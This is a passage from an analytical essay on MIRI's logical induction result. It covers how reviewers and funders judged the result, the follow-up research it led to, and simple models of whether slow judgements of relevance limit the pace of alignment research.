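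Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote a short note showing that the quantities depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI added the clarification to the paper. Before the review, Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called this result incorrect. He was wrong about the reviewers, but anyone who shared their doubt could check it against Taylor's note. The reviewer had identified a particular step, and both sides knew what kind of argument would repair it.

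On usefulness, one adviser thought that researchers should care less about how a system reasons in the long run and more about whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The adviser wanted more research like the work on Q-learning, a popular way of training a program by trial and error. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good the program's situation is, and researchers had found a correction, double Q-learning, that also improved the performance of modern systems.

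Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected the machine learning community to do it anyway and thought MIRI could contribute more by working on problems others were likely to neglect. This is a reasonable way for MIRI to choose its work, but it does not show that the neglected problems matter. The same adviser, commenting on inductive coherence, observed that a system can be safe without noticing every pattern, as long as it is properly unsure when it has no proof. Conversely, a system guaranteed to reason well eventually could be dangerously overconfident when someone uses it. Logical inductors have this weakness too, since their criterion allows any mistakes over a finite period.

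Another adviser doubted that the problems of self-reference in logic would arise in practice, because real AI systems will use heuristics and only occasionally prove theorems. Soares replied that heuristics approximate something, and probably won't work well if the thing they approximate doesn't work. His argument depends on a future system's heuristics approximating something a logician would recognise.

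Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. The first was how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of a system's reasoning, which was also the point on which he disagreed with Christiano. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. He thought this more likely than the advisers did. A reviewer could accept every theorem in the five results and still disagree with him on both questions. He hoped that the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving or failing to solve them.

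MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the ideas with its researchers. For inductive coherence, Soares gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call the work good, and the same chance that an adviser would think it important progress on AI risk. If MIRI was right that reviewers would probably be unimpressed either way, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against real progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when the progress was real and 90% of the time when it wasn't, poor reviews should lower a 50% probability of real progress only to about 47%.

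However, researchers with nothing to show could make the same prediction. A critic commenting on a MIRI fundraising post doubted that even experts in the field needed long conversations with the institute to see the value of its work, especially as some of the people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before. Soares replied that the results on delayed outcomes and inductive coherence were easy to obtain once someone looked for them, and that the proof for delayed outcomes had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by Garrabrant's insight that the two tasks were separate and that their obvious solutions conflicted. It is much harder for a reviewer to estimate the difficulty of having such an idea than of proving a theorem afterwards.

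### Dewey's 20% and 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agent foundations agenda that includes logical uncertainty.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as Solomonoff's were unsatisfying, and for the same reasons. He also accepted that some design mistakes in an advanced AI system would be catastrophic and that people might be unable to correct them later. As he understood MIRI's argument, designers without a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be disastrous. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed argument, but found the other versions less persuasive than this one.

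He gave this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, if the research reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. His counterfactual estimate, which took other alignment research into account, was about 10%, and he thought this figure should guide decisions. Both figures are for the whole programme and assume that it succeeds, so neither is the probability that logical induction itself will matter.

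Dewey's first reason was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The best-developed examples of such axioms were Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of it to an agent that chooses actions. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might also inspire researchers, but considered this a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

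He also worried that a practical approximation would lose most of the properties that made the theory attractive, though he said he had gathered no evidence for this. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail.

His next reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities might explain this. He believed that something similar had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he considered very good philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought highly of it, and he could point to no comparable group of experts for the rest of the programme. The reviewers of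 2016 had also mostly described the papers accurately, which suggested that they had not simply misunderstood the work.

Finally, Dewey was about 75% confident that a different approach was more promising, namely training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. He relied heavily on Christiano's argument that such a system need not imitate human judgement perfectly. Christiano argued that even a crude model of what people want implies that they would not approve of being killed, and that a system with roughly the right model would ask questions and accept correction, which would improve the model. Dewey thought it possible but unlikely that some of MIRI's topics, including logical uncertainty, would be needed to make this approach reliable.

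These reasons are not fully independent. Dewey called the advisers' opinion probably the biggest single piece of evidence for his point about advocates, and the advisers were the same four people who had reviewed the papers in 2016. One of them, Christiano, was also the main source of the rival approach. A commenter noted that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and suggested that they might share a blind spot. Another replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The first commenter then listed people on MIRI's research forum who might have been asked. They probably would not have been neutral either, because people who choose to work on a research programme tend to think well of it already.

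### The replies to Dewey

Soares replied that MIRI feared small mistakes made early in a design, and did not think that every trivial bug would be a catastrophe. He compared such mistakes to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. He thought a serious flaw in an AI design would most likely mean that the system did not work, or was misaligned in a way its developers could easily see but not repair.

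Soares also said that MIRI did not have a particular failure in mind when it studied logical uncertainty. He expected that people would need to understand this kind of reasoning to direct it at the right goals. As precedents he cited the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave engineers the right tools and which practitioners now use everywhere. Dewey had asked for a different kind of precedent, in which complete theories of AI systems had fixed faults in those systems. Both kinds are relevant, but they suggest very different probabilities that the research will prove useful.

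Another commenter made a more modest comparison, to temporal logic. Programs that run several processes at once are hard to write, because the processes may change the same data in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it" and check a design against them. This helps even though the logic leaves out the program's speed, memory use and appearance on the screen. A theory of logical uncertainty could help in the same limited way, but someone would have to write down a requirement on an AI system that is precise enough to check and useful over a finite period.

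Christiano addressed logical induction more directly than anyone else in the discussion. He wrote that logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve them too. Both rely on components that did well in the past and whose workings nobody understands. These are learned patterns in a neural network and successful traders in a logical inductor, and either might fail badly in a new situation. Christiano thought this was a good reason for MIRI to work on these shared problems before others such as self-reference and logical uncertainty. If he was right, an AI system could meet the logical induction criterion exactly and still have the same reliability problems.

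According to a passage that Bensinger quoted in the discussion, Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of working and believed that MIRI considered it obviously hopeless. Dewey's estimate depends on the same question, because the more likely it is that systems can safely learn from people, the less MIRI's theory can add. None of them was disputing a theorem, so verifying every proof in *Logical Induction* would not have given anyone a reason to change their estimate.

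Dewey could also have agreed completely with Soares's claim, made the year before, that logical induction was serious progress on two or maybe three of MIRI's big open problems. That claim was about progress on the problems, and Dewey doubted that solving them would help. Soares wrote in the fundraising post that MIRI had an ambitious goal of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, and that logical induction looked like a promising step. This would be a theory of an ideal agent like Hutter's, but one that is part of the world it reasons about and can reason about itself. MIRI did not produce such a theory by 2020, and *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant published in 2019, still presents most of the underlying problems as open. Progress after the theorem was therefore slower than Soares had hoped, although missing a very ambitious target is weak evidence against the research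 direction.

### An enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, months after Dewey's assessment, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, and this time it cited logical induction as a reason. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of the work by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both a close adviser to the funder and the wider machine learning community considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes this explanation.

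| Date | General support for MIRI | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | uncertainty about the poor review; MIRI's past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | one very positive review of logical induction; less worry that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | combined judgements of a committee |
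| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | combined judgements of a committee |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) doesn't mention logical induction. It says that the pros and cons were much the same as before and that a committee's combined judgements determined the amount. That amount includes money added in November 2019. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which MIRI (2020) announced as its largest to date. The theorem may have influenced the committee through the earlier assessment, but only the 2017 grant can be traced directly to the theorem.

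That grant does not show that Open Philanthropy judged logical induction relevant to alignment. The reviewer's name and arguments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer was praising the mathematics or its likely use in AI safety. Open Philanthropy also said that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more convinced that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. A funder can believe that and still expect the research to fail. Dewey had said that his 10%, and the fact that few others would fund the work, made him keen to support at least some of it.

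The effect of a single review also shows how little evidence Open Philanthropy had. About eight experts had been unimpressed by the earlier papers, and one was very impressed by the later result. This could be because logical induction was much better than the work that led to it, as MIRI had said it was, or because experts vary a lot in their taste for this kind of theory and Open Philanthropy eventually found one who liked it. More reviews of the finished paper by similarly qualified people would have helped to distinguish these explanations, at least for technical quality.

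The critic in the comments on MIRI's fundraising post bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to pay the money to MIRI. Because the bet was about a funder's opinion, they could settle it much sooner than a bet on whether logical induction would help to align advanced AI.

### Ten years of follow-up

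In 2016, someone with only college mathematics asked MIRI how to evaluate its work. Bensinger knew of no simple rule and recommended collecting many separate pieces of indirect evidence. His own list included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that logical induction was important and theoretically interesting, and the opinion of Open Philanthropy's advisers that logical uncertainty was unlikely to matter for safety. How researchers used the result is also evidence of its relevance, and there are now ten years of later work to add to such a list.

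The most direct continuation of logical induction is a mathematical theory of decisions for agents that are not logically omniscient, published by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer in 2023. The agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. Roughly, the agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent expects, and must follow those whose recommendations yield the predicted reward. The hypotheses resemble the traders in a logical induction market, except that they compete to guide actions instead of correcting prices.

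"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves, among other things, that a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average payoff. It also characterises the outcomes that several such agents can reach when they play a game repeatedly. The paper is good evidence that logical induction was fruitful, because the idea helped researchers pose and solve another problem that MIRI cared about. It is weaker evidence of relevance to alignment. The agent still learns what an option is worth by trying it, so the theory doesn't answer the objection that a powerful AI system should not take a disastrous action to find out how bad it is.

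Related work has continued into 2026, but not all of it depends on the theorem. Mercier and colleagues' result on Putnam's demands is on the same subject, but its proof relies on Tarski's theorem about truth. Levine's suggestion that programs could use the market price of "my opponent cooperates" would depend on logical induction, but it is a research proposal. A count of papers that mention logical induction would include all of this work, so it would be a poor measure of how many papers needed the theorem.

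In 2022 Christiano, who had been one of the first two people outside MIRI to review the result, proposed a different way to reason about unproved claims with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. Someone estimating a quantity first assumes that its parts are independent, then revises the estimate after finding an argument that they are connected. For example, about one number in ln N is prime near N, so a first estimate of the probability that N and N + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if N is an odd prime, N + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime, so the estimate should rise. They hoped that a general theory of such estimates would help people explain the behaviour of neural networks, but they did not yet have a method that met all their requirements.

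This shows that a researcher concerned with practical alignment still thought uncertainty about mathematical facts was worth studying, which is some support for the choice of problem. It also suggests that the solution may not come from logical induction. If the newer approach eventually succeeds, people will have to judge how much of it Christiano would have done without the theorem. He had been working on logical uncertainty since at least 2014, so the theorem's contribution could be small.

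Nobody seems to have published an application of logical induction to a working AI system. The implementation on PyPI runs the algorithm on toy examples. In his discussion with commenters, Dewey suggested looking at AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, because it has to estimate the results of calculations about future moves that are too long to carry out. Researchers could have asked whether a theory of logical uncertainty explains how such a program fails, which would have been a fair test on an existing system.

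The lack of such results counts most against the hope that engineers would approximate logical induction. If that were easy and clearly useful, someone would probably have done it in ten years, given how many people now work on machine learning. The lack counts less against the hope that the theorem will remove confusion, since a clearer idea can influence a designer without leaving a trace in the software. It counts for very little if hardly anyone tried, which is quite possible. A machine learning researcher in 2017 had many easier ways to get a paper published, and had no theoretical reason to expect good results within a fixed time.

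Some of the missing work may also have been secret. After 2017 MIRI did some new research whose results it did not publish by default. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris says that he mostly worked on this research, which involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing related things, and that he could not answer many questions about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of it used logical induction. But in December 2020 MIRI reported that the newer research directions had largely failed, so they are unlikely to have included an important unpublished application.

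MIRI's later change of strategy is harder to interpret. In January 2024 the institute said it was very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its priorities. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. MIRI still held that aligning a very capable system requires a deep understanding of how the system reasons, but it had become more pessimistic about whether anyone would reach that understanding in time. Its decision therefore depended on a forecast of AI progress as well as on the value of its research, and does not necessarily mean that the people who knew logical induction best had decided it was irrelevant. Someone who expected advanced AI to take another fifty years could agree with MIRI about the difficulty of alignment and still want more work on logical induction.

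## Which kind of check limits the speed of research

In January 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough. One possible reason is that researchers can check within months whether a theorem is correct but may need many years to learn whether it matters, so they keep working without knowing whether they chose the right problem. How much this delay slows research depends partly on what we mean by speed.

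### Three measures of speed

Theorems proved and checked each year are the easiest output to count, and the number of papers is a rough substitute. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that the institute had released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, or about eight a year.

One can also measure the speed of research by the number of useful results per year, meaning correct results that make advanced AI more likely to be aligned. Another measure is the time until people know how to align very capable AI systems.

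A kind of check limits the speed of research, on one of these measures, if speeding up that check would help a lot and speeding up the other would help very little. The time needed to check correctness here includes the time spent finding and writing the proof, because the proof has to exist before anyone can check it.

If research speed is measured in correct results per year, checking correctness is the only kind of check that can limit it. A mathematician who used to need a year for each theorem and now needs six months has doubled her output, regardless of how useful anyone thinks the theorems are.

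Useful results a year are the product of two numbers:

useful results a year = correct results a year × share of them that are useful.

Suppose a group proves ten theorems a year and one of them is useful. It can get two useful theorems a year by proving twenty or by choosing its problems twice as well. Proving theorems faster therefore helps, as long as the share of useful theorems stays the same. But if the whole group is working on a problem whose solution will not matter, that share is zero, and proving ten times as many theorems still produces no useful results. The share may also fall as the group gets faster, because it runs out of good ideas and starts on worse ones.

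The time until the problem is solved also depends on whether people can recognise relevant results. Suppose one theorem in fifty would make AI systems safer, but nobody can tell which one. Engineers will probably not build on it, and other researchers will not know to extend it, so it may do no good until somebody recognises its relevance.

### The argument that relevance is the limit

The argument has four premises.

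1. It takes much longer to learn whether a theorem is relevant than whether it is correct.
2. Most directions that look promising lead to correct theorems that do not help, so it matters a great deal which direction researchers choose.
3. Researchers would choose much better if they knew whether their earlier results had helped.
4. No quicker source of guidance, such as expert judgement, is nearly as good.

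If all four are true, judging relevance faster would bring a solution much closer, while proving theorems faster would mainly produce more theorems of unknown value.

A patient reader can work through the eight-page existence proof for logical induction in days, but people have disagreed about the theorem's relevance for ten years. This difference in time is easier to show than the claim that most promising directions fail, which is itself a claim about relevance. Someone who accepts Dewey's estimate of about 10% for MIRI's programme may find that claim plausible, but Soares presumably would not.

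*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives some support to the premises about guidance. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Human judgement is also systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and the paper includes among these deciding which research directions deserve more effort. If this is right, researchers cannot simply rely on their sense of what is promising. But poor judgement may still be better than none, and it matters how much better.

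### If research waits for the verdict

The numbers in this model are invented. A group needs 12 months to prove a theorem and then 60 months to learn whether it mattered, and it doesn't start on another direction until it knows. Each direction therefore takes

12 + 60 = 72 months.

If the group learns to prove theorems ten times faster, the total falls to 1.2 + 60 = 61.2 months, a saving of 15%. Even instant proofs would leave 60 months. If the group instead learns to judge relevance ten times faster, the total falls to 12 + 6 = 18 months, a saving of 75%. Speeding up one stage of a process cannot save more time than that stage used to take, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

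The difference grows with each attempt. If each direction has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the group needs ten attempts on average. Ten attempts take 60 years at the original speed, 51 years with faster proofs, and 15 years with faster judgements of relevance.

The model assumes that the group does nothing useful while it waits and that the stages come in a fixed order. But people can sometimes judge relevance before anyone has a proof, by supposing that the theorem is true and asking what they would do with it. If the answer is "nothing", the group saves the 12 months as well. Dewey took this approach, making estimates on the assumption that MIRI's research would succeed. The model also treats the 60 months as fixed, although a proof may reveal what a theorem is good for.

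### If researchers choose among many directions

The second model, also only an illustration, doesn't include waiting. A group considers n possible directions and works on the one that seems best. Each direction has a true value and an apparent value, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, r, measures how good the group's judgement is. If r is 1, the group sees the true values, and if r is 0, its choice is no better than random.

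If the two values follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve), a direction with apparent value y has a true value of r × y on average. So the expected true value of the chosen direction is

r × M(n),

where M(n) is the expected largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. M(10) is about 1.54 and M(100) is about 2.51.

| Correlation between apparent and true value | Best-looking of 10 | Best-looking of 100 |
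|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 |

A group with poor judgement (r = 0.2) raises its expected gain from 0.31 to 0.50 by considering 100 directions instead of 10. If it keeps to 10 directions but improves its judgement to r = 0.8, its expected gain rises to 1.23. With r = 0.2, it would have to consider more than a billion directions to reach 1.23, because M(n) grows very slowly. Each additional direction is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

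Faster proofs increase n if they let a group explore more directions before it commits itself, while a better check of relevance increases r. In the model, improving the relevance check therefore helps more, but the comparison is a little unfair, because going from 0.2 to 0.8 is an enormous improvement in judgement and nobody knows how hard it would be to achieve. Raising r to about 0.33 would help as much as the tenfold increase in directions.

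*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applied a model of this type to the search for new drugs. Drug companies test large numbers of molecules in laboratory dishes and in animals, hoping the results predict what will happen in patients. In the model, a molecule either succeeds or fails, and successes are rare. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between the test and the outcome in patients could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, extra testing hardly helped.

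They proposed this to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though many of the tools got vastly better. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the most predictive tests led to successful treatments, and researchers then moved on to diseases for which only worse tests existed. Whether or not they are right, the drug industry's history shows that an enormous increase in the number of candidates does not necessarily lead to more successes per dollar.

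The selection model assumes that the directions are independent, that r stays the same as n grows, and that the group can pursue only one direction. It also assumes that the directions' values follow a bell curve. If one direction in ten thousand is worth more than all the others together, having it on the list may matter more than ranking the list well. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, though not always, found similar results.

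### Why researchers may not need a verdict

Researchers in basic science rarely wait to learn whether a result was useful before starting on the next one. A group that starts a new proof as soon as it finishes the last still waits 72 months for its first verdict, as in the sequential model, but by then it has proved five more theorems. If it proves theorems ten times faster, it has proved fifty more by then, all chosen without knowing whether the first one helped. Whether this is a waste depends on how similar the theorems are. If they all rest on the same mistaken idea about what alignment requires, one negative verdict means all fifty-one are irrelevant.

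Science has made great progress despite such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves had to travel through. Physicists gave it up after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They had not waited to find out whether the aether existed before doing more physics, and their later work settled the question. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology, where testing is harder. They also argue that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes, because people may discover an error only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

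This last point is about assessments of whether a particular AI system is safe. A theorem about assigning probabilities to unproved sentences endangers nobody unless someone relies on it for such an assessment. If it turns out to be irrelevant, several mathematicians have lost the time they spent on it. Theorists therefore have less reason to wait for verdicts than the people who decide whether to release an AI system. They still need some way to discover their mistakes eventually, and more theorems will not provide one if none of them leads to a testable prediction.

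Researchers can also rely on taste, their sense of which problems are worth working on, and forming an opinion takes an afternoon instead of 60 months. If taste is accurate enough, the slow check hardly matters. The accuracy of taste in this field is unknown, but there are some figures for computer science in general. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two separate committees review some of the same papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, and the two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.55. Among accepted papers, quality scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22.

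These figures make r = 0.2 seem a reasonable guess, but they don't measure r. The accepted papers had all scored well, and correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers only the top of a range. Citations also measure attention more than usefulness. A theorem about alignment could be widely cited without affecting any AI system, in which case a reviewer's ability to predict citations would be weak evidence about r.

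Researchers probably also need feedback to develop taste. A mathematician who guesses that a problem will be tractable finds out within a year or so, and after twenty such guesses she has a fair idea of how far to trust her judgment. Nobody has had that kind of practice at guessing which theorems will help to align advanced AI. Asking more experts won't necessarily help. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first and predicts the final outcome poorly. Adding reviewers with the same training may have the same effect.

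MIRI did use a kind of proxy. In MIRI's question session of October 2016, Soares said that he would have lost confidence in the institute's approach if it had produced nothing of the calibre of logical induction within five years. The theorem made him more confident that MIRI's mathematical intuitions were good and that its way of attacking vague problems worked. This is a sensible test, and the result came in far less than five years, but it tests whether MIRI can solve the problems it sets itself, not whether solving them helps to align AI. Soares acknowledged that logical induction "isn't that big a result", that it was one step on a path and not a tool for aligning actual AI systems, and it hardly changed his plans.

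Another answer in MIRI's question session contains a forecast about machine learning researchers who find AIXI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, useful. It gives a 70% chance that at least 40% of those who spend a couple of hours on the paper would think logical induction at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. A survey could check this in a few weeks. The result would tell us something about the researchers' taste, but not whether they were right.

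Finally, different groups can work in parallel. If ten groups each pursue a different direction, all ten verdicts arrive after 72 months instead of 720. If each group has an independent one in ten chance of being on the right track, there is a 65% probability that at least one is. This is a strong reply to the sequential model, but it requires ten groups, so the number of people also becomes a limit.

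### Theory that a benchmark can test

Researchers who try to make AI systems more capable also produce theory, and they can often find out quickly whether it is useful. Bowkis and colleagues describe how these researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), change the training process, and repeat.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers recommended the correction to Q-learning as an example, and it is a good one. A program trained by Q-learning estimates how much reward each available action will bring and uses the highest estimate as its prediction of the reward it will get. The estimates contain random errors, and the highest one is more likely than the others to be too high. If ten actions are all really worth 0, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average. This is M(10) from the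 selection model, where the option that looks best of ten is also usually worse than it looks. The correction, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to judge its value, which removes most of the overestimate. A sceptic who accepted the mathematics but doubted that the correction made any practical difference could train one program with it and one without, and compare their scores.

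No comparable experiment exists for logical induction. Researchers need to know whether very capable AI systems will do what people want, but nobody can safely deploy one to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the systems they are worried about. Bowkis and colleagues regard that judgement as one of the difficult fuzzy tasks. If a theorem has no connection to any of the substitutes, researchers don't have a score to interpret.

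Some work on alignment does have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. According to the paper, these measurements are only proxies for how a deployed system will behave, and the gains might not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. But researchers can at least see which of two methods scores better. Some theories of highly capable AI also lack benchmarks. For example, nobody can run AIXI and compare its score with another program's. The speed of research therefore depends on whether a theory makes a difference that someone can measure soon, and theories of capability do this more often than theories of alignment.

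A benchmark can also be misleading. In the selection model, a benchmark makes n very large because people can use it to try thousands of ideas, but r depends on how well the score predicts what they care about. In capabilities research the score is close to the goal, since a higher score on a good programming test is most of what the developers want. A test of honesty is useful to alignment researchers only if systems that pass it are also honest when nobody is testing them.

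### The attempts before logical induction

The four years before the theorem provide a test of the argument. If slow judgements of relevance held up the work on logical uncertainty, there should be signs that researchers waited for such judgements or chose badly because they lacked them. The table combines Garrabrant's dated account of the work, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, with papers from the period.

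| Date | Attempt | What was still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Demski's method, coherent in the limit | only weak guarantees at any finite time |
| 2013 | probabilities proposed by Marcus Hutter and colleagues | no program can even approximate them |
| 2013–14 | Garrabrant's first method | some observations changed its probabilities absurdly |
| March 2015 | an algorithm that handles unpredictable digits | the probability of a single sentence might never settle |
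| autumn 2015 | a modified version of Demski's method that respects logical relations early | no help with unpredictable digits |
| January 2016 | an algorithm that passes a harder test with digits | no proof that it is coherent in the limit |
| February 2016 | logical induction | meets both requirements |

Garrabrant's first method looked for sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but didn't, and repeatedly adjusted them. In December 2013 he described it to Demski, who thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own method. They spent months trying to prove that the adjustments would eventually settle, and gave up when they noticed that the method could drastically lower a probability in response to the wrong sort of observation. Demski's method had problems too. It fails on a question, described in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, about how to choose initial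 probabilities for mathematical statements.

After a visit to MIRI in August 2014, Garrabrant set himself a more definite target, the Benford test. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposes it as a minimum standard for any fast method of assigning probabilities. The test uses a sequence of numbers that grow too fast for anyone to compute their digits. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. An algorithm passes if its probability for "the nth number begins with a 1" approaches that figure. Garrabrant's group failed for about six months before he found an algorithm that passed, which he considered "really hacky and ugly".

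He then noticed that this algorithm and Demski's had opposite strengths and decided to look for one method that had both. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presents the division itself as the exciting result, although nobody yet knew how to combine the two solutions.

In February 2016, about ten months after setting this goal, Garrabrant realized on his walk to work that both halves were special cases of a single requirement: no gambler with limited money can win an unlimited amount from the market. One kind of gambler would profit if the algorithm misjudged the digits, and another if its limiting beliefs were incoherent. Taylor pointed out that they could restrict the gamblers to continuous strategies, and that same day they showed that a market can withstand all such gamblers. Garrabrant writes that this first version already had nearly all the properties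 in the final paper.

The account doesn't mention anyone in these cases waiting to learn whether a solution would make AI safer. The researchers dropped or revised their methods because of a counterexample, an impossibility proof or a missing property, and most of these were found within months. Checking proofs didn't take long either, since the central one took a day. The researchers spent years finding out what to ask for, which is the obstacle that Garrabrant and colleagues describe in the paper, and then finding the right idea. Of correctness, adequacy and relevance, adequacy was the main difficulty. The Benford test helped because it turned part of a vague aim into a question with a definite answer.

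Writing also took a long time. The first algorithm to pass the Benford test dates from March 2015 and the paper about it from October. For logical induction, MIRI dates the first draft of the shortened version to 6 August 2016 and the technical report to 12 September, about seven months after the discovery. For much of that period, the researchers were also unsure whether to make the result public. Soares later thought MIRI could have written less and finished sooner.

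The history is evidence against the claim that slow judgements of relevance delayed the theorem, but they may still delay a solution to the alignment problem. A group with definite tests and good feedback can quickly solve a problem that doesn't matter.

The period after the theorem is more relevant to that question. Work was fast at first, and about a month after publication MIRI's newsletter (2016) listed four new forum posts on variants and properties of logical inductors. Later work was slower, and the most direct continuation of logical induction, a theory of bounded decisions, took seven years to appear. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers could easily prove more theorems about logical inductors but did not know which would help with alignment, though one would also expect it if hardly anyone was working on the subject.

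### Few people and little money

Garrabrant's account supports the second explanation. He says he got very lucky when he described his idea to Demski, who turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. Because so few people were attempting it, losing one of them could have delayed the result by years.

MIRI was also small. In the autumn of 2016 it employed seven technical researchers and seven research contractors, two of whom were interns. It had hired two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, including Garrabrant, Taylor and Critch. Its budget was $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016, and it expected to spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017. These budgets covered the whole institute, and logical uncertainty was only one of its topics. In the long term, it planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers, with a budget of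 $3 million to $4 million.

If seven researchers and their associates produce about eight papers a year, twice as many people might produce sixteen. They could also pursue more directions at once, so not knowing which is right would matter less. But Soares did not describe money as the only constraint. He looked for people with the right intuitions for turning vague problems into mathematics, and he had not found that these came with seniority. He also considered technical writing a serious obstacle, though he was not very concerned about supervision. More money would have been more likely to get MIRI a technical writer than to lead someone to Garrabrant's idea.

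*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper about the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, argues that progress is limited mainly by the need to build institutions that can carry out this research, and that more capable AI will not remove that limit. Similarly, ten more mathematicians may not accomplish much if no organisation can train them, divide the work among them and get developers to use what they find.

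These explanations also overlap. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than it had considered giving, partly because its advisers doubted that the research would be useful. If a quick and trustworthy check had shown that logical uncertainty mattered, MIRI would probably have had more money and more applicants. If it had shown the opposite, the researchers could have moved to something else. The slow check may therefore have caused some of the scarcity. But the scarcity predated the advisers' opinion. Philosophers and logicians had written about the problem for decades, yet in 2013 Garrabrant knew of almost nobody else attempting what he was.

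### How to tell the explanations apart

The most informative test would be to see what happens when many more people work on agent foundations while judging relevance remains as slow as it is now. If a shortage of people was the main limit, the central open problems should be solved sooner, and other groups should begin to use the solutions. If judging relevance was the main limit, researchers should prove more theorems but still disagree about which ones to build on, and few people outside the field should find a use for any of them.

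MIRI received much larger grants after 2017, and by its own account its newer research had largely failed by the end of 2020. This is some evidence that money alone was not enough. But MIRI had also changed its research directions, so we can't tell how the same money would have worked if MIRI had spent it on logical uncertainty.

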